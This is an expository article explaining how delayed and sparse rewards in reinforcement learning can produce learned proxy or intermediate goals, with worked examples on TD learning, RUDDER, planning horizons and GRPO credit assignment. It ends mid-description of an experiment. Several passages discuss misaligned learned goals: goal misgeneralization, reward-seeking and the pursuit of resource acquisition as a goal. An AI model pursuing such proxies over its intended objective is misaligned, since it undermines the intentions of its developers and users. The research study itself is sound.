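# How Delayed and Sparse Outcomes in Training Produce Learned Intermediate Goals

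## What delayed outcomes and learned intermediate goals are

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, by giving it a numerical reward when it does well and adjusting it to earn more reward. In many tasks, the reward depends on something that happens late or rarely, and the agent must first take steps that earn no reward. The agent may come to pursue those steps as goals in their own right, much as people want food and love and not only descendants.

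A simple example is a maze game called Keys and Chests, in which only opening a chest earns reward. The agent picks up any key it touches, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the surplus keys earned nothing and fetching them delayed its reward.

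An episode is one run of the game from start to finish. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. The outcome signal is the feedback on whether the learner achieved what the training is for, here the reward for opening a chest. The horizon is the number of steps over which an action's consequences count. Designers often set it through a discount factor γ a little below 1, so that a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its full size. With γ = 0.99, the reward for a chest 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full size, and the reward for one 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004%.

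Langosco and colleagues call the failure in the maze "goal misgeneralization", meaning that the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that differs from the one rewarded in training. Collecting keys is a proxy goal, one that coincided with the rewarded outcome in training but is not the same thing. It is also an intermediate goal, a state or event before the outcome that the learner acts to bring about. Some proxy goals are not intermediate. When the same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem. Yellow coincided with reward in training because it was the color of the line, not because it was a step toward reaching it.

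### Late outcomes and rare outcomes

An outcome is delayed when its signal arrives many steps after the actions that caused it. It is sparse when the signal is absent or zero at nearly every step, or is seldom positive. For example, a salary paid reliably at the end of each month is delayed, and a slot machine's immediate but rare payouts are sparse. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that research often conflates the two. Delay makes it hard to work out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for the outcome, a problem called credit assignment. Sparsity makes learning hard because there is seldom any outcome to assign credit for.

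The *Survey* also distinguishes two sources of delay. In some tasks, the agent must keep acting correctly before it is rewarded, as when it picks up a key and has to carry it to a distant door. In others, the decisive action is complete and only the feedback is late, so nothing the agent does in the meantime affects the reward. Most credit-assignment methods treat closeness in time as a sign of influence, so they tend to reinforce whatever the agent did just before the reward.

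Reward density is a poor measure of how hard a task is. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define it as the share of possible state transitions with a reward above the base value, which is usually zero. In their example, a small maze has 101 transitions, three of them rewarded. Disabling up to four of the unrewarded transitions raises the density from 0.0297 to 0.0309, yet an agent exploring at random then reached the exit less often. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which adding a positive constant to every reward removes sparsity without helping the agent learn. On that paper's account, the relevant quantity is the mutual information I(A;Z|S), which measures how much knowing the agent's actions A helps predict the return Z (the total reward that follows) given the state S. If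 this is close to zero for the initial policy, the agent has no signal to learn from.

Molinghen and Lenaerts also varied delay while holding density fixed. In their grid world, agents have to cross laser beams to reach an exit, but crossing a beam earns nothing by itself. The researchers added a bonus for each agent's first crossing of each beam, designed to leave the best policy unchanged, and delayed it by zero to four steps. On average over 30 training runs, agents learned better policies when the bonus came sooner. This is good evidence that delay by itself impairs learning, but it is not evidence that delay creates intermediate goals, because the researchers supplied the bonus themselves and measured how often the agents reached the exit. Keys and Chests does not show whether delay creates such goals either, because the ratio of keys to chests changed between training and test, not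 the time between picking up a key and using it.

### The argument from slow feedback

Carlsmith (2021) briefly states the claim that late or rare outcomes push training towards intermediate goals. He writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that if the true objective gives slower feedback, agents that pursue proxies with faster feedback have advantages.

1. Training selects policies by how well they perform. It does not set their goals directly.
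2. Several different goals would produce good performance in training, among them the true objective and various things that lead to it.
3. When the outcome is late or rare, an agent guided by the outcome alone seldom finds out whether it is on the right track. An agent guided by a nearer proxy finds out sooner.
4. The agent guided by the proxy therefore improves faster, and training favours it.
5. The proxy survives training, and the agent goes on pursuing it in situations where it no longer leads to the outcome.

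Step 3 is the weak point, because something has to supply the faster feedback. Carlsmith's example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent must take many correct steps in sequence to find the keys that let it leave a level. Agents do better when they are directly rewarded for finding sensory data they cannot predict well, an incentive resembling curiosity. But designers added that incentive, so the example doesn't show whether an agent trained only on the slow outcome would develop a substitute of its own. Step 5 is also open to doubt, since further training could remove a proxy that reduces the agent's reward. Carlsmith allows that once agents are sophisticated enough to understand the selection criteria, the best performers might be those that care about the criteria for their own sake, and calls how often such problems occur an open empirical question.

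*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had reached a similar conclusion from a different premise. It considers a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective of its own. If that objective is the rewarded outcome, the model has to work out while it is running which more immediate results lead to that outcome. If the objective is a good proxy for the outcome, training has already found such a result, and the model can spend its computation on better plans. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would learn not to stub its toe only by realising that stubbing it slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The benefit of using a proxy depends on a fairly stable causal link between the proxy and the outcome, though an imperfect link might be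 enough if the proxy saves enough computation.

The two arguments differ on what would weaken the pressure towards proxies. More frequent feedback on the true outcome would weaken Carlsmith's argument, but it would leave the argument from computation largely intact as long as the chain from action to outcome stayed long and complicated. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, focus on a third variable, which is how consistently a goal correlates with reward. They expect policies to learn the goals that correlate most consistently, and suggest acquiring resources as a candidate because so many tasks require it. Policies could learn such goals even if every reward were prompt.

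The timing of a delayed reward can indicate the right goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with a reward that depends only on the lamp. The reward arrives when the lamp lights, not when the button is pressed, so the training data contain enough information to tell which of the two determines the reward. But an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light behave identically, so training that selects on behaviour alone cannot favour one over the other.

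An agent that learns to pursue keys when it is rewarded for opening chests would be a case of what Hubinger and colleagues call side-effect alignment, in which pursuing the learned objective directly causes the rewarded outcome. In what they call instrumental alignment, the agent pursues the rewarded outcome as a means to something else. Their example is a robot that has the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner and cleans the floor to do so, but stops once it discovers the soil in a potted plant. Langosco and colleagues nonetheless list keys as an instrumental goal, because keys are useful only for opening chests.

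### Predictions, subgoals and goals pursued for their own sake

An agent that heads for a key may be in any of three conditions, and ordinary training seldom reveals which. In the first, it has learned to predict reward. Its value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation, is high when it holds a key. A key can have high value even though it brings no reward itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference between value and reward with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and expect them to keep her healthy. An assistant that mistakes one reason for the other will choose the wrong meals for her.

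When an agent seeks keys because it predicts that they lead to chests, getting keys is an instrumental goal. The agent drops this goal once keys stop leading to chests, but it would keep a terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines two reward functions for the maze, one that rewards chests alone and one that rewards keys as well. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, both lead to nearly the same behaviour. In most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that optimizes the second takes long detours for keys it can never use. Training only on levels with few keys therefore gives little basis for preferring one goal to the other.

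Psychologists use the devaluation test to find out whether an animal's behaviour still depends on its outcome. In the standard design, which Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Separately, the experimenter pairs the pellets with an injection that makes the rat ill, so it develops an aversion to them. The rat then gets the lever again, but pressing must no longer deliver pellets, because the rat could otherwise learn afresh that pressing has an unpleasant result. If the rat now presses less than control rats, which had pellets and illness on separate days, it must have been pressing because it expected a pellet and wanted one. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses a milder version, which lets mice fill up for 45 minutes on the flavour of drink that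 their lever presses used to earn, and compares their pressing with a day on which they filled up on another flavour.

To apply this test to the maze, an experimenter would make chests worthless and check whether the agent still collects keys. Keys were a subgoal if the agent stops, but if it continues, it may either value keys as a terminal goal or be acting out of habit. Bouton and others interpret a rat's continued pressing for pellets that it would refuse to eat as habit, a response that the surroundings trigger without any outcome in mind. Ngo and colleagues say a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. To check for this, an experimenter could rearrange the maze so that the old movements no longer reach the keys. Finding a new route to the keys would suggest a goal,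 while repeating the old movements would suggest a habit.

It is harder to make an outcome worthless to a trained network than to a rat. A rat can learn that pellets now make it ill, but a network whose weights are fixed can't learn that chests have lost their value unless something in its input indicates this. The experimenter may have to change the environment instead, as Langosco and colleagues did by providing surplus keys. This makes the extra keys useless but leaves the chests valuable, so it is a related but different test.

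### Four routes to an intermediate goal

The argument from slow feedback left open where the faster feedback comes from, and the most obvious source is the designer. People who write reward functions often reward means as well as ends because, as Marklund and colleagues note, dense rewards can produce useful behaviour more quickly than sparse ones. The curiosity bonus in Montezuma's Revenge and the bonus for crossing lasers are both examples. If the agent then pursues the means at the expense of the end, it is maximizing the reward its designers wrote, and the delay mattered only because it gave them a reason to reward the means.

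An outer process can do the same thing without a designer. Evolution selects for reproduction, and it has produced brains in which eating is immediately pleasant and injury immediately hurts. An internal reward is a reward signal that the agent computes internally and that evolution or an outer training process has shaped. Such a signal might exist because the true outcome is slow to arrive, but the individual animal learns from fast feedback.

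The learner's own value estimates are another possible source. After an agent has opened a few chests, its estimate of the value of holding a key rises. Many learning methods strengthen actions that raise estimated value, so picking up a key can work like a reward during learning even though nobody assigned a reward to it. Whether the agent keeps seeking keys after they stop being useful depends partly on whether it continues to learn and corrects the estimate.

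An intermediate goal might also arise without faster feedback. If training strengthens everything the agent did in a successful episode, it strengthens key collecting along with chest opening, since no episode succeeds without a key. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes the general effect in language models, where traits that the reward does not target become more common when they appear in the outputs that training makes more probable. A trait that spreads this way could be a fixed response rather than a goal.

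In two rival accounts of the same training, the intermediate step does not become a goal in its own right. The first is that training produces reward-seeking, in which the agent chooses whatever it expects the grader to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that such an agent's behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. The second is that training produces habits tied to the contexts in which the agent learned them, with no goal behind them.

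## How a late reward is carried back to earlier steps

The learner's own value estimates are the easiest source of faster feedback to study mathematically. The standard way to learn them is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which can work from a single reward at the end of a task.

TD learning estimates the return, which is the total discounted reward from some moment on. If r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on, the return is

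G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is the discount factor. The true value of a state is the average return when the agent starts there and follows its current policy. The learner does not know this average, so it keeps an estimate V(s) for each state s and corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward for the step between them. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how large a correction the learner makes. The term in square brackets is the TD error, which neuroscientists have compared with the activity of dopamine neurons. It is positive when the step went better than the old estimate implied. It can be positive even when r is zero, if the learner's estimate for s′ is high enough.

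### Ten states in a row

Suppose an agent passes through ten states in a fixed order and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the tenth, with γ = 0.9. The tenth state has a true value of 1, the ninth 0.9, and the first 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. All the estimates start at zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α = 1, so each update replaces the old estimate.

On the first run, the first nine updates change nothing, because each step earns no reward and leads to a state with an estimated value of zero. The last update raises the estimated value of state 10 to 1. On the second run, the step from state 9 to state 10 raises the estimate for state 9 to 0.9, and each later run carries value back one more state.

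| After run | State 10 | State 9 | State 8 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.39 |

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works through a three-state version in which the agent sometimes wanders back and forth, and the values 1, 0.9 and 0.81 still appear in successive runs. Learners normally use a smaller α, which averages out chance variation but slows this process further. With α = 0.5, state 1 still gets its first update on run 10, but its estimate rises only to about 0.0004. The estimate reaches half the true value after 19 runs.

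The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, is to wait until the run is over, calculate the return that followed each state, and move that state's estimate towards it. In the ten-state row with α = 1, this gives every state its correct value after a single run.

The drawback is that the return can be noisy. Suppose a coin toss at each step also adds 1 to the reward or subtracts 1 from it. The true values stay the same, but the return from state 1 now includes ten coin tosses, which give it a standard deviation of about 2.15 around a mean of 0.39. A learner would need to average about 460 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.1. A one-step update for state 1 includes only one toss, because it uses the estimate V(s′) in place of the later rewards.

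In a row of 1,000 states with γ = 0.99, the first state has a true value of 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004. One-step updates take 1,000 runs to change its estimate at all. The coin tosses add so much noise that a Monte Carlo learner would have to average about 26 billion runs to shrink it to the size of that value.

Part of this difficulty comes from discounting and part from the delay itself. With γ = 1, the first state would have a value of 1 however long the row was, but the one-step learner would still need 1,000 runs to carry the reward back to it, and the Monte Carlo learner's estimates would still include the noise of 1,000 coin tosses. Discounting also changes what the agent should do. With γ = 0.99, a guaranteed reward of 0.0001 at the start is worth more than the reward of 1 at the end, so an agent that takes it and never reaches the end is correctly maximizing its discounted reward.

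The outcome in the row is delayed but not sparse, because every run ends in reward. Suppose the agent must choose between two moves in each of the ten states, and a wrong move ends the run. An agent that chooses at random then finishes about once in 1,024 runs. Until it does, every TD error is zero, so there is no reward to carry back. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats finding the first success as a problem of exploration, separate from credit assignment. It describes the minimum success rate that a credit-assignment method needs as a fundamental open question.

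### Bias, noise and the length of the delay

Many methods fall between one-step updates and full returns. An n-step update adds the rewards from n steps to the estimated value of the state reached. Eligibility traces combine the updates for every n. The learner keeps a number for each state, called its trace, which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by γλ at every step. After each step, every state's estimate changes by α times the TD error times the state's trace. Murphy shows that λ = 0 gives the one-step method and λ = 1 gives the full return.

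Traces help a great deal when the delay is short. With λ = 0.9 and α = 1, the first run through the ten-state row raises the estimate for state 1 to 0.81⁹, or about 0.15, whereas one-step updates would leave it at zero. In the row of 1,000 states with γ = 0.99, the same λ gives the first state a trace of about 10⁻⁵⁰ by the time the reward arrives, so traces hardly help with very long delays.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves general results about both kinds of error. TD learning's estimates are biased, or systematically wrong, until information about the reward reaches them. If the reward comes only at the end and all estimates start at zero, an action i steps before the end gets its first update no sooner than i runs after the first reward, and that update is scaled by α^(i+1). With eligibility traces, the signal is multiplied by (γλ)^k over k steps.

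From this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay. Their conclusion applies to agents whose paths vary because the environment is random or because they are exploring. The number grows much more slowly when the agent always follows the same path. With α = 0.5, the first state in a row of m states reaches half its true value after 2m − 1 runs, which is 19 runs for ten states and 1,999 for a thousand.

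Monte Carlo estimation has no such bias, but its variance accumulates along the path. Write q(s,a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s, and a′ for the next action. The variance of the return is then

Var(s,a) = Var[r] + γ²(E[Var(s′,a′)] + Var[q(s′,a′)])

The middle term passes the randomness of later steps back to earlier ones, so one uncertain event near the end of a task adds noise to the estimates for all the situations that can lead to it. The number of these situations grows exponentially with the delay at first, then linearly once the event affects nearly every situation at each earlier step. TD learning drops the middle term because it treats the estimate for the next state as a fixed number. This reduces noise but increases bias, and a longer delay makes both noise and bias worse.

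### How a predicted reward comes to work like a reward

Many agents use value estimates to train their policies. In an actor–critic method, an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates value. Training makes an action more likely if the TD error after it is positive and less likely if the error is negative.

On the second run through the ten-state row, the step from state 9 to state 10 earns no reward but produces a TD error of 0.9. If the agent had a choice of moves in state 9, training would strengthen the move into state 10 as if it had earned a reward of 0.9. By the eleventh run, state 1 has a positive value, so a move from outside the row into state 1 produces a positive error of about 0.35. A key can come to reinforce behaviour in the same way, which provides the faster feedback that Carlsmith's argument depends on.

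Each state's value is still a prediction, because it depends entirely on the reward at the end. Suppose that reward is removed. With α = 1, the estimate for state 10 falls to zero on the next run, the estimate for state 9 on the run after that, and so on back to the first state. If the designer had attached a reward to reaching state 5, that reward would continue to support the values of the states leading up to it. An agent with reaching state 5 as a terminal goal would likewise keep pursuing it, whereas a learner that only predicts reward would eventually stop.

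This correction can be slow, though. State 1 keeps its full value of 0.39 for nine runs after the reward disappears. If the agent can choose at the entrance between a certain reward of 0.2 and entering the row, it will enter ten more times and earn nothing. With 1,000 states, a one-step learner with α = 1 would take 1,000 runs to correct state 1's value, while a Monte Carlo learner would correct it after one. Slow updating therefore delays the start of the agent's pursuit of an intermediate state and also prolongs that pursuit after the reward is gone. Once training ends and the network's weights are fixed, no further correction occurs.

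Stale values make the devaluation test harder to interpret. An agent that acts on stored values will keep heading for the intermediate state because the test gives it no chance to update them. An agent that has reaching that state as a terminal goal, or that acts out of habit, will do the same. An agent that plans with a model of the row would change course once it had the information that the last step no longer led to reward.

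Value estimates can also be too coarse. A network cannot store a separate number for every situation, so it gives similar estimates to similar situations. In the training mazes of Keys and Chests, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so an extra key nearly always allowed the agent to open an extra chest. A critic that added a fixed amount for each key would have predicted well there, but in a maze with ten keys and three chests, it would value the tenth key as highly as the first. This could be why the agent collected surplus keys, in which case keys need not have been a terminal goal. The *Survey* describes q-values in general as brittle when the environment suddenly changes, because they measure how actions correlate with outcomes and contain only the knowledge needed for the current task.

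### Moving the reward itself

Some methods handle a delayed reward by assigning it to the earlier steps that led to it. RUDDER, proposed by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, uses a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, to predict the final return at each step of a run. The reward for a step is the change in this prediction from the previous step. For example, if the predicted return rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the agent picks up a key, the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.5. In the ideal case, each reward equals the change in the action value q from the previous step, and the expected future reward is always zero.

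This rewards an intermediate step promptly without a designer choosing it. But RUDDER adds a correction at the end of the run so that the total equals the original return. For example, an agent that collects a key but never uses it gains 0.5 and later loses that 0.5. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the correction leaves the best policies unchanged.

The guarantee covers the best policies but not a learner's behavior during training. One variant of RUDDER judges an action solely by its immediate redistributed reward, which is correct if the redistribution is ideal. If the network wrongly gave credit for surplus keys, this learner would not count the later correction and would keep collecting them until the network's predictions improved. The paper acknowledges that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards. It also describes an earlier method, Temporal Value Transport, which uses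 a learned prediction of value as a "fictitious reward" and does not guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

One experiment in *RUDDER* tests late feedback without also requiring intermediate steps. An agent makes 20 moves on a 15 × 15 grid, but only the first two affect its reward. Going up and then right loses 50 immediately and gains 150 at the end. Any other opening gains 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better opening far faster than TD methods with eligibility traces, and faster than several forms of reward shaping, which add rewards for apparent progress.

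The agent has no intermediate goal to learn in this task, because nothing it does after its second move helps. The immediate rewards favour the wrong opening until information about the late reward reaches the opening moves. Delay alone can thus lead a learner to prefer a smaller, earlier reward to a larger, later one.

The results on ordinary video games were more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested a standard algorithm with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games. It learned faster with RUDDER on 32 games and faster without it on 20. In Bowling, where the reward came only at the end of the episode, RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

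Hindsight methods use the outcome to reconsider the actions that came before it. One formula in the *Survey* gives an action the credit

A = (1 − π(a|s)/P(a|s,z)) · z

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and P(a|s,z) is the probability that it chose a, given that the return turned out to be z. Suppose an agent picks up a key in 20% of all runs but in every run with a return of 1. The key then gets a credit of 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8. An action that is equally common in both sets of runs gets zero.

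The formula does not include the number of steps between the action and the outcome, so the credit does not fade with delay. The learner still has to estimate P(a|s,z), and it needs some successful runs to do so. Another hindsight method treats whatever state the agent reached as if it had been the goal, so the agent can learn even from a failed run. This trains the agent to reach many intermediate states when they are set as goals, but gives it no reason to prefer any of them when no goal is set.

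### Why a shorter horizon can do better

Because a distant reward is so hard to learn from, an agent might do better by ignoring it. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that this can be true even when computation is unlimited. The paper distinguishes the discount factor used to judge the agent, γ_eval, from the one the agent uses to plan, γ. The agent estimates from data how its actions change the state, finds the best policy for that estimated model using γ, and is then judged in the real environment using γ_eval.

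A small γ protects the agent from errors in its model. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the best policy doesn't depend on how actions change the state, and errors in modeling those changes do no harm. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some model, so the agent has more ways to choose wrongly. Jiang and colleagues prove that the set of such policies never shrinks as γ rises, and that it grows from a single policy to at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

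They then bound the loss, meaning the largest shortfall in value from any starting state compared with the best policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ (γ_eval − γ)R_max / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √[log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward per step, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and it vanishes when γ = γ_eval. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

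When γ_eval = 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to 90R_max and lowers the multiplier in the second term from 20,000R_max to 200R_max. No policy can lose more than 100R_max in this case, so the bound gives little information about the size of the loss unless there is a great deal of data. It is more useful for explaining why the best γ lies between the extremes.

The experiments support that explanation. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99, and gave the planner 5 to 50 short runs of data. On average, the best planning γ was well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data. They found the same pattern in a game where the planner had an accurate model but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of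 samples. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that cannot observe the full state, though only for finite sets of states.

Planners that use neural networks show a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) varies how far a planner looks ahead in a learned model without changing the trained weights. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of them were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the original setting, because errors in the model's predictions accumulate.

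These results support the premise that optimizing for a distant outcome can work badly, but they don't show that an agent will replace the outcome with a proxy. In Jiang and colleagues' random problems, every action had its own reward, so a short-sighted agent always had something useful to maximize. In the ten-state row, a planner that looks three steps ahead finds no reward from the first seven states.

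A short planning horizon is useful only if something valuable lies within it. The planner can add the learned value of the last state it considers, as an n-step update does. It then plans to reach states with high estimated value, including any whose estimates are outdated or too coarse. Another solution is to change the reward. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) learns a modified reward so that an agent with a short horizon still collects a high total. Without the modified reward, the agent failed when γ rose above 0.99, even though its task had a finite length. At γ = 0.99, the modified reward increased the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400. This is weak evidence of an improvement because there were only five training runs per setting, but the method is a clear example of an outer process giving a short-sighted learner a nearer goal.

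### From tables to large networks

When the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state, as in the ten-state row, TD learning converges to the correct values under suitable conditions. As Murphy explains, it can diverge when a neural network computes the estimates, because each update moves the network towards a target that depends on the network's own output. There is therefore no general guarantee that a large network's estimates predict reward accurately, or that more training will make them accurate.

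Even an accurate estimate would leave the agent's goal uncertain. In an actor–critic method, the critic may assign a high value to holding a key, but the actor chooses the actions, and designers can discard the critic after training. The actor might have learned to plan a route to keys, or it might only turn towards key-shaped objects. Theorems about bias and variance concern how quickly and accurately reward information reaches an action. They do not distinguish between these two actors, because both could receive the same updates and behave identically in training.

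Some training methods have no critic. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that value estimates are highly biased in long tasks with sparse rewards, and that a critic as large as a language model uses a lot of memory and can make training unstable. Developers of language-model agents therefore often use methods that compare the final rewards of several complete runs. A language model trained this way might still form an internal estimate of how well a task is going, but the TD update does not explain how.

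## How one reward for a whole run strengthens whatever went with success

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a language model without a critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and a grader scores each finished attempt. The algorithm then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Because each attempt has only one score, every step in it gets the same credit, including steps that didn't contribute to the result.

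The credit for an attempt is its reward minus the mean reward of the group. In the version that Soubki and colleagues use, the algorithm then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The credits below are for eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

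| Successes out of eight | Credit for each success | Credit for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every credit is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the group.

Long tasks produce many such groups. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of getting through each stage of a task and earns reward only for finishing the whole task. With ten stages, it finishes about 35% of its attempts, and about 3% of groups are all successes or all failures. With fifty stages, it finishes about 0.5% of its attempts and learns nothing from about 96% of groups. When an attempt succeeds, it is usually the only success in its group, so everything the model did in that attempt gets a credit of 2.65.

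GRPO credits the first step of a successful attempt as strongly as the last, however long the reward is delayed. In the ten-state row, by contrast, one-step TD learning needed ten runs to carry any value back to the first state. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the return for every action equals that reward (ignoring discounting).

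The drawback is that a single attempt doesn't reveal which steps mattered. If an agent fetches a key and then fails to reach the chest, GRPO makes fetching the key less likely, along with every other step in the attempt. Over many attempts, fetching keys still becomes more likely, because it occurs in every success and only some of the failures. A useless step that is equally common in successes and failures becomes more likely after some attempts and less likely after others, and these changes cancel out on average. But a useless step that happens to be more common in successes also becomes more likely.

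### The Price equation

Soubki and colleagues describe this effect with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to explain how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. In their version, the population is the set of a model's possible attempts at its tasks, and a trait is any measurable property of an attempt.

Let s be an attempt's score on the trait, for example 1 if the model made a backup of its files and 0 if it didn't. The trait level T is the average of s over all attempts, weighted by how likely the model is to make them. A training update changes these probabilities. Let ω be an attempt's new probability divided by its old one, so ω = 1.5 means the attempt became 50% more likely. The average of ω under the old probabilities is 1, as long as training doesn't introduce attempts that were previously impossible.

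The update might also change the trait score of a given attempt, by an amount Δs. With every average E taken over the old probabilities, the change in the trait level is

ΔT = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s]

= E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]

= Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The last line uses the definition of covariance, Cov(ω, s) = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], and the fact that E[ω] = 1. The first term in that line, called selection, is positive when attempts that have more of the trait become more likely. The second, called transmission, is zero for any trait observable in the attempt itself, because an attempt that includes a backup, for example, still includes one after the update. Transmission matters for internal traits, such as how strongly the network represents some concept while it produces the attempt, because training can change what happens inside the network even when the output stays the same.

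Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and four succeed. Three of the successes and one of the failures began with a backup, so the habit has a level of 50%. An update then multiplies the probability of each success by 1.5 and of each failure by 0.5. The new level is

(3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5) / 8 = 62.5%

The covariance is 0.125, which accounts for the whole increase. This calculation does not depend on why successful attempts had more backups. Perhaps backups rescued two attempts that would otherwise have failed. Perhaps the model sometimes works carefully, and when it does, it both makes backups and avoids mistakes. The pattern could also be luck. If four of eight attempts include a backup and four succeed, and the two are unrelated, at least three of the successes will include a backup about 24% of the time.

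For a trait that is either present or absent, with weights of this kind, the increase works out as

ΔT = p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀)

where p is the share of attempts with the trait, q₁ is their success rate, and q₀ is the success rate of the others. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.125. The formula also shows why very rare traits spread slowly. With the same difference in success rates but a starting level of 1%, the same update would raise the level by only about half a percentage point. If no attempt has the trait, selection cannot produce it.

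If training kept strengthening the same four successful attempts at the expense of the four failures, the habit would approach 75% of attempts, since three of the four successes include a backup. By then every attempt would succeed and every credit would be zero, so training would neither spread the habit nor remove it. This is relevant to the last step of Carlsmith's argument, that a proxy survives training. Further training under GRPO removes a habit only if attempts that include it score worse than attempts that don't, and an unnecessary backup may not lower the score.

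In practice, strengthening one attempt also strengthens others that resemble it. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured how much an update on one solution to a maths problem would raise the probability of another. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods. The paper defines a strategy as a group of attempts that respond to updates in the same way. It proves that GRPO and two related algorithms will, with high probability, concentrate nearly all the probability for a given problem on one strategy. The proof requires accuracy to stay above zero and below 100%, and it sets certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of attempts. A habit that always accompanied the winning strategy would then approach 100% instead of 75%, and a habit found only in losing strategies would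 nearly disappear.

In the experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning trained the model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies it had already seen in its pretraining data. Choosing among these strategies sometimes contributed more to the gains than getting better at any of them. This suggests that many of the habits that spread during reinforcement learning were already in the model, and that which habits spread may vary by type of task.

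### Incidental traits and useful shortcuts

Soubki and colleagues first tested trait hitchhiking, their name for the spread of untargeted traits, in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that determined how likely it was to earn reward. Some actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but, by design, had no effect on reward. GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward function was the same in every case. This shows that a trait can spread without helping to earn reward.

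They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, such as "Another person suggested D", and only a correct final answer earned reward. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version of the training data, and a control version had no suggestions. Each training run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question, and they ran every condition three times.

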